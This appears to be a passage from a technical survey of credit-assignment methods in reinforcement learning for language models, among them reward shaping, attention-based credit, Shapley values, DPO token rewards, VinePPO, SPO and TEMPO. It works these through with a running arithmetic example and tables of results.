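This is *potential-based shaping*. The added terms telescope over a whole answer because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If finished answers have zero potential, the terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential of the prompt. The total reward of every answer to the prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

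In the running example, take the chance of ending right as the potential:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verifier's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, change in potential | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| A, shaped reward | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| C, verifier's reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, change in potential | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| C, shaped reward | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

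A leads C by 1 before and after shaping. Because this potential is the true value, each step's shaped reward equals its advantage. But a potential of random numbers would preserve the best policy just as well, so the theorem does not guarantee that the credit is accurate.

In *RED* (reward redistribution), Li and colleagues also show that shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged, so any gain must come from estimating them better. With shaped rewards and a critic $V$, the temporal-difference error is the same as with the original rewards and a critic $V + \Phi$, so a good potential leaves the critic less to learn. At $\lambda = 1$, the potential acts only as a baseline.

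The best policy also stays the same under a weaker condition, which is that the total reward of every answer to a prompt shifts by the same amount. However, PPO credits a token only with the rewards that follow it, which is valid only if the earlier rewards were fixed before the policy chose the token. Shaping meets this requirement because the potential depends only on the prefix, but rewards computed from the finished answer generally don't meet it.

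### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a position with a weighted average of information from other positions, and these weights are the attention weights. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the last layer uses when it predicts the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$ and $R$ for the score, the token's reward is

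$$\beta\, \alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\, \mathbf{1}[t = L]\, R,$$

where $\beta$ here sets how much of the score to redistribute. This takes almost no extra computation, but the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens.

Suppose the weights of the three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and $\beta$ is 1. Answer A's score of 2.1 is divided into 0.21, 0.42 and 1.47, and C's score of 0.6 into 0.06, 0.12 and 0.42. C's false product gets a positive reward because C's score is positive and attention weights are never negative. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token reward has the same sign as the score.

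The ABC paper presents its method as potential-based shaping, with the score times the attention weight accumulated so far as the potential. A potential must be a function of the prefix, but after the same first step this one is 0.21 in A and 0.06 in C. The paper's derivation treats the rest of the answer as determined by the prefix, which is true if the policy always picks its most probable token, but not when it samples, as it does in training.

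ABC preserves each answer's total reward, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change PPO's updates. Answers A and D differ only in their last step, and their scores differ by 2.3. With the weights above, the rewards for the last step differ by only 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.61. The other 0.69 is in the rewards for the earlier steps, and PPO doesn't credit those rewards to the last step.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a version that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training:

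| Task | Policy | PPO | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, AlpacaEval's automated judge preferred ABC's answers to PPO's 69% of the time. But spreading the reward evenly across tokens was enough to produce 0.66 of the 0.77 points of extra reward.

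An even spread contains no information about which tokens matter, so most of the dialogue gain may come from having rewards throughout the answer. With $\lambda$ = 0.95 and a new critic that predicts zero everywhere, the first token's advantage in a 100-token answer contains 20% of the score if the score is spread evenly, but almost none of it if the score arrives at the end. Spreading the score matters less once the critic is accurate. In the film-review task, PPO became less stable as the continuations grew longer, while all the versions with token rewards, including the even spread, remained stable.

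On film reviews, dividing the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights helped. Using the policy's attention weights instead gave about the same reward as ordinary PPO, so the reward model's weights probably contain some information about what raises the score.

### Differences between prefix scores

*RED* applies the reward model's output layer at every token instead of only the last. The reward for a token is the change in score that it causes:

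$$\tilde{r}_t = R_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - R_\phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0 and C's prefixes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. C's steps then get +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3. The false product gets a negative reward even though the answer's score is positive, which is impossible with ABC. The rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score.

*RED* meets the shaping condition exactly, with the prefix score as the potential. The first step also gets +0.6 in A, because its reward depends only on the text so far. The method therefore amounts to adding the reward model's prefix scores to the critic's predictions.

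Li and colleagues tested it on question answering (a dataset called Nectar) and on summaries of Reddit posts, with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward scores are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Base model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with *RED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Questions | LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 |
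| Summaries | LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | not tested | 1.67 |

ABC scores below ordinary PPO in all four comparisons, contrary to the results of Chan and colleagues. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights did not capture the reward model's true credits and misdirected the policy's training.

A higher reward score also did not always mean better text. For LLaMA on questions, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with *RED* to its starting point 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with ordinary PPO. For LLaMA3 on summaries, the rates were 78.5% with *RED* and 79.0% with PPO.

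Redistributing a reward among tokens leaves the best policy unchanged, but training can still end with a different policy. In theory, redistribution should not help RLOO, which compares only the total rewards of whole answers, because it shifts all totals for a prompt equally. With RLOO, *RED* raised LLaMA's score by 0.33 on questions and 0.003 on summaries, compared with 2.02 and 0.004 with PPO. On a third task, which combined a helpfulness model with a harm model, *RED* raised RLOO's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%.

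### Shapley values over spans

*RED* adds steps in the order in which the policy wrote them and records how much each raises the score. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, average over every possible order. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are $N$ stretches of text, such as tokens, phrases or sentences. If $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the stretches in the set $S$ are present, stretch $i$ gets

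$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The program replaces missing spans of the answer with blanks and sets the score of an empty answer to 0, so the Shapley values add up to the full answer's score. A span that never changes the score gets a value of 0.

For answer C, suppose that the scores are 0.6 for step 1 alone, −0.3 for step 2 and 0.3 for step 3. Suppose also that they are 0.3 for steps 1 and 2, 1.2 for steps 1 and 3, 0 for steps 2 and 3, and 0.6 for all three. The table shows how much each step raises the score when it joins, for each of the six orders:

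| Order of joining | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.65 | −0.40 | +0.35 |

The top row shows how *RED* divides the score. The Shapley value assigns slightly more blame to the false product because it also includes how much better the first and last steps score without that product.

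Cao and colleagues also cite potential-based shaping, but their proof shows only that every answer keeps its total reward, which is enough to preserve the best policy. The proof doesn't establish a potential, since step 1's credit of 0.65 depends on scores that include C's later steps, and the same step in A would usually get a different credit. PPO's updates therefore have the same flaw as with ABC, because part of a late step's effect ends up in the rewards of earlier steps.

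Exact Shapley values require a score for each of the $2^N$ subsets of $N$ stretches, which means 8 scores for three stretches and about a million for twenty. *SCAR* instead uses a variant called the Owen value, which groups neighbouring stretches and treats other groups as single blocks, so the number of scores grows only with the square of $N$. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries for 1,000 steps still took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar.

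The table gives the average reward on test prompts for three tasks:

| Task | Policy | PPO | Even spread | *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges preferred *SCAR*'s summaries to those of ordinary PPO 61% of the time and its responses to instructions 56% of the time. Against ABC, the figures were 60% and 55%.

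Such comparisons are unstable, as the results for the even spread show. Here it helped on film reviews and hurt on instructions, while Chan and colleagues found that it hurt on the same film-review data and helped on a closely related dialogue task. One team measured reward during training and the other afterwards, but a reversal on both tasks suggests that gains of this size depend partly on settings unrelated to credit assignment.

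### Token values from preference training

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier, but replaces the reward model's score with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

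This score is a sum over tokens, so each token's term is its share of the score. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a token that training made twice as probable contributes +0.07, and one that training made one-eighth as probable contributes −0.21.

Rafailov and colleagues show what the shares mean if training finds $\pi^*$, the best policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

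This is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the log-ratios meet the condition. But $V^*$ is the value under the best policy and can differ greatly from the value under the policy in training. Working backwards from the end of the answer gives

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

an average over continuations by the reference model. If the chances in the running example are the reference model's and the verifier is the judge, C's steps get these credits:

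| $\beta$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 | −0.55 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.77 |

At $\beta$ = 1, the credits are close to the changes in the chance of success. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy would almost always correct the false product in the third step. The false product therefore gets little of the blame, and most of it goes to the third step for not making the correction.

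A real DPO model only approximates $\pi^*$. If the training data determined the score of every possible answer, they would also determine how each score is divided among tokens, because the next-token probabilities after each prefix must add up to 1. But DPO trains on only a few answers to each prompt, and the loss constrains only the difference between their total scores, so the division among tokens depends on how the model generalises.

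Rafailov and colleagues checked the shares by changing parts of an answer. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The model's token rewards changed at both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is the right kind of test, but the evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

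Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, feed the log-ratios to PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model and then gives each token the reward

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. At the last token, the program adds an ordinary reward model's score, which Zhong and colleagues include to prevent extremely long or short answers.

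One argument for token rewards is that they can shorten the search for the best answer. With $A$ possible tokens and $H$ positions, a learner that sees only each answer's total reward may have to try all $A^H$ answers. With token rewards, it can rule out every answer that shares a bad beginning. In an example with two tokens and three positions, this reduces the number of trials from 8 to at most 4. This depends on the token rewards being correct.

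The experiments trained Llama-3-8B on general instructions and measured win rates adjusted for length or style:

| Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.4% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 27.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 13.2% | 14.5% | 16.2% | 20.3% |

SimPO is another method that learns directly from preferences. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data.

These gains can't all be due to better credit assignment, because RTO optimizes a different reward from PPO. RTO's reward combines the DPO model's log-ratios with the score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, while the PPO run used an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The log-ratios alone would also add little to DPO. Without the final score, the best policy under RTO's reward is the DPO model if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ is larger, the best policy amplifies the changes that DPO made to the reference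 model. An improvement over DPO must therefore come from this amplification, the final score or PPO's training on fresh answers.

### What a score for half an answer means

The main objection to *RED* and *SCAR* is that they apply the reward model to text unlike its training data. The model was not trained to predict the final score from a prefix, which is also why it was a poor starting point for the critic in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. *SCAR*'s inputs are even less like the training data, since a calculation with its middle line blanked out, for example, is neither a complete answer nor a prefix.

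A partial defence of *RED* is that a bad potential does limited harm. If the reward model gave every unfinished answer the same score, every token except the first and last would get zero reward, and training would change little. If the errors vary from prefix to prefix, the critic can learn to cancel them, but until it does, a low $\lambda$ gives tokens the wrong credit. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, adjusting the last one to preserve the total. *RED* still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the variation in the rewards. But a reward model's systematic errors, unlike random noise, do not average out over many answers.

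A large attention weight need not identify the cause of a score. Cao and colleagues point out that much of the processing behind the score happens in earlier layers. By the last layer, the representation of a full stop can contain information about the whole sentence before it. In their example, a film review, ABC gives significant credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important early words. *SCAR* gives the word "moving" +4.0 and assigns negative rewards within the phrase "disturbing to sit through".

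The credits in that example are plausible, but the main evidence for ABC, *RED* and *SCAR* is the reward or win rate of the trained policy, which also depends on how dense the rewards are. Two 2026 experiments described earlier tested the choice of tokens more directly. Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights, and the test of OAR replaced tokens. Both experiments supported the choice of tokens for the methods they tested, but these results don't necessarily apply to attention weights, prefix scores or Shapley values, which are different quantities.

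The problem is harder for reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues say that *RED* cannot accurately reward each step of a solution, so they expect little improvement on mathematics or code without specialised data, such as the step labels used to train process reward models. These methods cannot divide the score of a verifier that checks only the final answer, because it has no attention weights and fails any unfinished answer. Cao and colleagues note that the value of a partial answer would ideally be the expected reward when the policy fills in the missing parts. A verifier could supply this value, but doing so would take many more samples.

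## Measuring a step's effect by resampling from it

A training program can estimate the value of an unfinished answer by having the policy complete it several times and averaging the rewards the judge gives the completed answers. To credit a step, the program makes this estimate from the prefix before the step and again from the prefix after it, then subtracts the first estimate from the second. The judge scores only complete answers, so it can be either a verifier or a reward model.

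Suppose the policy continues answer C nine times from 17 × 20 = 340 and reaches 408 five times. It continues nine more times from the false product, 17 × 4 = 58, and reaches 408 once. The false product's credit is 1/9 − 5/9 = −0.44, close to the true change of −0.5. Developers also use such continuations to label data for process reward models.

### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put this method into PPO in place of the critic. The name comes from the "vine" variant of an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, which estimated values by restarting from intermediate states. Few environments allow such restarts, but text generation does, because the program can simply give the policy the prefix again. One round of training runs as follows:

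1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The program splits each answer into steps, at line breaks for grade-school problems and also at punctuation for competition problems. It splits long steps further at equals signs.
3. From the prefix at the start of each step, the policy generates $K = 9$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and their average reward is the estimated value, $\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R(\eta_k)$.
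4. Every token in a step gets the advantage $\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the prefixes before and after the step. For the last step, the answer's own reward takes the place of $\hat V(s')$.
5. PPO's clipped update trains the policy on the original eight answers. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the program then discards them.

The gradient estimate is unbiased for any $K$, even 1, because each average is correct in expectation. A larger $K$ only reduces the noise.

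Some of the credits Kazemnejad and colleagues report are easy to interpret. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy proposes to compute $f(4)$ instead of finding the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step gets a credit of −0.6, and the correct algebra after it gets 0.

### What nine continuations can show

A continuation from a prefix with value $p$ earns 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. With a success rate of $p = 0.6$ and $K = 9$, the standard error is 0.16. A step's credit is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add. The table gives the standard errors for the first step of the running example, which raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, and for C's false product, which lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1.

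| Continuations per prefix | Value of 0.6 | First step (+0.1) | False product (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With nine continuations from each prefix, the estimated effect of the false product is 2.6 standard errors from zero. The first step's effect of +0.1 is too small to distinguish from noise, and its estimated credit is negative about one time in four. The program would need about 200 continuations from each prefix for the first step's effect to reach two standard errors.

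The noise also affects neighbouring steps in opposite directions. Each prefix's estimate enters the credit of two steps with opposite signs, so an estimate that is too low by chance lowers the credit of the step before it and raises the credit of the step after it. This may have happened in another of the printed solutions, which writes $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as a single fraction. Replacing $\frac{2 \cdot 7}{7}$ with $\frac{14}{7}$ gets −0.3, and adding the numerators gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe neither step as meaningfully wrong or insightful, though they think both affected the chance of success. If each value came from nine continuations, a single estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance would explain both numbers.

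Training can still work when individual credits are this noisy, because the errors average out over many answers. For the first step, the credit varies by 0.23 from answer to answer, compared with 0.49 under uniform credit. The average therefore reaches two standard errors after about 22 answers that contain the step, compared with about 100 under uniform credit. But those 22 answers need 18 continuations each, or about 400 in total, so for this step it would take less computation to generate more answers and give them uniform credit.

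Resampling is more worthwhile at other steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in competition solutions hardly change the chance of success. If the policy is already certain to finish correctly, every continuation reaches the right answer and the next step's credit is exactly 0, whereas uniform credit still pushes up the probability of every token in that step. VinePPO leaves such steps out of the loss. Continuations also take less compute than training on answers of the same length, because they don't need a gradient.

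### Comparison with the critic

To measure the critic's error, Kazemnejad and colleagues re-estimated the value of each prefix from 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They used the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath on competition problems and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the 256-sample value. The critic's share of correct estimates started low and rose to 65% during training, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%.

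An estimate from nine continuations often fails that test when the prefix's true value is intermediate. If the true value is 0.6, the estimate is within 0.05 only when exactly five of the nine succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. VinePPO's high share of estimates that pass must therefore come largely from prefixes whose value is near 0 or 1. The critic often failed even on these, giving high values to prefixes almost certain to fail and low values to prefixes almost certain to succeed.

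A second test measured whether the critic could identify the best of five possible next steps, all written by the policy from the same prefix. For most of the training run, it gave the best step the highest value little more often than the one in five expected from guessing. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises early prefixes, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones.

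The same critics scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values. This is probably because much of that variance lies between problems, some of which are easy for the policy and some nearly impossible. A critic can learn to tell easy problems from hard ones and still be unable to compare two possible next steps in the same solution, which credit assignment requires.

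VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that train on selected answers, with both models tested and on both grade-school and competition problems. The lead was larger on the competition problems. The table compares its speed with PPO's on these, on the same hardware for each model:

| Model | PPO, seconds per training step | VinePPO, seconds per training step | Training steps to match PPO's best | Time to match PPO's best |
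|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller one, taking one ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, should cut training time by a factor of 1.9, so the factor of 3.0 suggests that the early steps ran faster than average. VinePPO also needs no memory for a critic, which took 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy each time. Each step took longer, but training reached a given accuracy sooner.

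It is less certain how much of this is due to better values. Tuning PPO gave $\lambda = 1$, at which the critic serves only as a baseline and a step's credit depends on everything that happens after it. VinePPO credits a step with the difference between the values before and after it, so it changed both the source of the values and how much of what follows a step affects its credit. PPO's critic also lacked the pretraining and separate targets that Yuan and colleagues later used to repair PPO. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO gave each method 64 training answers per question but did not count VinePPO's continuations.

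The answers had at most 1,024 tokens. A competition solution of this length has about eight steps, so one answer needs about 72 continuations and a batch of 512 answers needs about 37,000. Solutions with tens of thousands of tokens would need far more, and each continuation would be longer.

### Fewer places to measure

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, resample from fewer prefixes. They argue that the value can change only where the policy might have written something else, so they look for tokens that the policy gave a probability below 0.9. Their method, SPO-chain, ends a segment after every five such tokens, even mid-sentence, and estimates the value at each boundary with nine continuations.

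These tokens often coincide with mistakes. In one problem, a seller has 24 maple trees at \$300 each, but the policy computes 600 × 300. It gives the 6 a low probability, and a 2 in its place might have led to the right product.

SPO-chain also masks the loss so that only the low-probability tokens receive the segment's credit. The table gives the accuracy of RhoMath on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, with and without the mask:

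| Training method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Resampling alone adds 9.3 points to GRPO, and the mask alone adds 7.9 without generating any continuations. Together they add 11.0, so the gains mostly overlap. A developer can get most of the improvement from the mask alone, which takes much less compute. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and may reduce overfitting.

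Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than ending it after every five, while ending it after every 100 was much worse. SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO on GSM8K and spent less time generating. With DeepSeekMath on competition problems, it matched VinePPO using far fewer segments.

### Trees that reuse their samples

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations. SPO-tree, Guo and colleagues' version for long solutions, trains on them. The policy generates six different 600-token openings from the prompt, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and then finishes each of the resulting 36 texts in six ways, producing 216 complete answers. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the tree takes 198,000 tokens to generate, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate answers.

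The value of each segment's endpoint is the average reward of the answers that continue from it. The segment's advantage is this value minus the average for the six alternatives written from the same prefix. The early values, where most of the outcome is still undecided, are averages over 36 answers each, and the later ones over six. The program spreads each question's answers over eight rounds of training to avoid overfitting to one question.

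Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, under three limits on length:

| Limit in tokens | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead almost disappears when the model's output length isn't limited. The training mostly taught the model to reach an answer in fewer tokens, which is useful, rather than to solve harder problems. GRPO also ran without the mask in this comparison, and the mask accounted for much of the gain on GSM8K.

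The shared beginnings that Sullivan and Koller analysed already make an ordinary group of answers into a tree. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this tree without generating anything extra. Their method, TEMPO, estimates the value of a prefix as the average reward of the answers in the group that share it, and adds the change in this value to GRPO's advantage:

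$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

With the average rewards worked out earlier for the shared beginnings of answers A to D, the advantages at the points where the answers diverge are:

| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | +1.33 | +1.67 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −0.67 | −2.33 |

C's false product and D's false sum get the largest penalties. C's correct first step still gets −1 because GRPO's term remains.

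The weakness is that real answers can diverge long before the decisive step. Once an answer differs from all the others, its estimated value stays fixed, so the correction is zero for every later token. The token where it diverged receives the whole difference between the answer's reward and the group's expected reward. If the answers diverge at the choice between "First" and "Let's", that stock phrase gets the extra credit instead of the decisive step thousands of tokens later.

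Tran and colleagues nevertheless report consistent gains with two Qwen3 models:

| Test | Parameters | PPO | GRPO | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1.7 billion | 81.6% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 4 billion | 87.4% | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 1.7 billion | 52.9% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 4 billion | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.2% |

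TEMPO also led on four benchmarks outside the training data. A version of GRPO that updates only high-entropy tokens did worse than plain GRPO in most of the tests, so concentrating updates on uncertain tokens doesn't explain TEMPO's results by itself.

Deliberate branching does not depend on chance overlaps. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) argues that sampling only one answer per thought gives a noisy estimate of the thought's value, however the loss is normalised. On a trajectory prediction task, its branching method, GRPO-MA, had an average error of 111.6, compared with 140.8 for GRPO and 135.9 for Dr. GRPO, which changes only the normalisation. TreeRPO, which branches at fixed intervals, had an average error of 114.0 with the shorter of two intervals and 123.4 with the longer, at which short answers hardly branch.

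With a fixed budget, the program must also choose which prefix to continue from next. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) bases this choice on the gradient, which it splits into contributions from individual prefixes, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that prefix. Another continuation helps little at a prefix where all outcomes are the same, or at one the policy almost never reaches.

Using results to decide where to sample or when to stop can introduce bias, however. If the program sampled continuations from C's false product until one passed, then recorded the share that passed, its estimate would average 0.26 instead of the true value of 0.1. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) shows that deciding where to expand a tree after seeing outcomes biases the gradient in general, even though each continuation is a fair sample. Crediting a prefix with its best continuation instead of the average adds to the bias. With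 four continuations, the best one passes 97% of the time from a prefix with value 0.6, and 34% of the time from the false product.

### Shapley values for steps

The difference in value between neighbouring prefixes credits a step only in the position where the policy wrote it. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges a solution's steps into alternative chains and averages each step's marginal contribution across them. This average is a sequential version of the Shapley value from the previous section. Dropping steps with zero credit can then shorten the reasoning.

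The paper reports better results than GRPO, RLOO, VinePPO and SPO on seven benchmarks. The largest gains were 11.6% in accuracy and an 18.1% reduction in tokens. The averaging also changes what the credit means. The policy would almost never write 340 + 68 = 408 before computing 68, so a contribution measured in that order is weak evidence about the choice the policy actually faced.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) keeps the order of the actions and replaces some of them. It estimates what the outcome of a recorded attempt would have been if a baseline policy had chosen those actions in the same circumstances. For text, the circumstances are only the prefix and the random draws, but for an agent they also include the outside world.

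### When the text is not the whole state

When a language model books a trip or repairs a program, it changes things outside its own text. Resampling from a given turn therefore requires restoring the files, the database and the open web page to their state at that turn. A program can copy a file system in a container, but it can't unsend an email, and a live shop may have changed its prices by the time the second continuation starts. Even when restoring is possible, resampling takes many runs. Cui and colleagues logged an average of 47 turns per software repair attempt, and nine continuations from every turn of an attempt that long come to 423 partial attempts.

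Zhang distinguishes three kinds of restart. The weakest feeds the text back to the model. Reprocessing a prefix this way can slightly change the token probabilities, which adds noise to token-level credit. A stronger restart avoids this by resuming the model's exact internal state. The third kind restores the environment, which neither of the others does. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to see how much their results differ. A step's effect is meaningful only if it exceeds this variation.

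Uniform credit also becomes less useful here. Zhang cites experiments in which PPO with one reward per attempt failed to learn effective behaviour over many turns, and others in which agents began repeating themselves. He estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times lower with 100 turns than with one. That is consistent with measuring noise as variance, but the factor would be ten if noise were measured as standard deviation.

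*GiGPO* (group-in-group policy optimization) compares the actions a policy took in states that several attempts at the same task happened to visit, so it doesn't need to restore any state. Suppose five attempts at an online purchase reach the same page of search results. Three open the first product, and two of these succeed. The other two attempts search again and fail. The page's average reward is 0.4, so opening the product gets 0.67 − 0.4 = +0.27 and searching again gets −0.4. GiGPO combines this credit with GRPO's comparison of whole attempts.

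The groups resemble TEMPO's, except that the attempts may have reached the page in different ways. This makes matches more frequent, but earlier events can then distort the comparison. If some attempts had already noted the right size and colour, the note would make the policy more likely both to open the right product and to succeed later, so the click would get credit for some of the note's effect. Matches are common in a small simulated shop, which has few pages, but rare in software repair, where almost every edit creates a state that no other attempt has visited.

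A critic can estimate a step's value without restarts or matches. *Turn-PPO* assigns values and advantages to turns instead of tokens, so fewer steps separate an early action from the final reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$ applied at each of 47 turns, about 9% of the final reward's weight reaches the first turn directly, whereas almost none reaches the first token when the same $\lambda$ is applied at each of 17,000 tokens. Zhang describes the related methods AgentPRM, which learns turn-level values with generalized advantage estimation, and ArCHer, which trains its critic on stored attempts. All such critics predict from the text available to the agent, so they average over whatever that text leaves out.

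Hindsight offers another route. With pass-or-fail rewards, Bayes' rule turns the advantage of action $a$ into

$$A(s,a) = V(s)\left(\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{pass})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The probability in the numerator is how often the policy took this action among the attempts that went on to succeed. In the running example, if 68 and 58 are the only options, a value of 0.6 after the first step implies that the policy writes the correct product 62.5% of the time. Among successful attempts, the share is 93.75%, which is 1.5 times as high, so the advantage is 0.6 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.3, as before. The policy writes the false product in 37.5% of all attempts and 6.25% of successful ones, so its advantage is −0.5.

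Counting these shares would require many attempts from the same state. According to Zhang, *HCAPO* extends hindsight credit to language-model agents by using a generative model to verify actions after the fact. This takes little compute and works when earlier states can't be restored. But a model given the successful outcome may also credit unnecessary turns.

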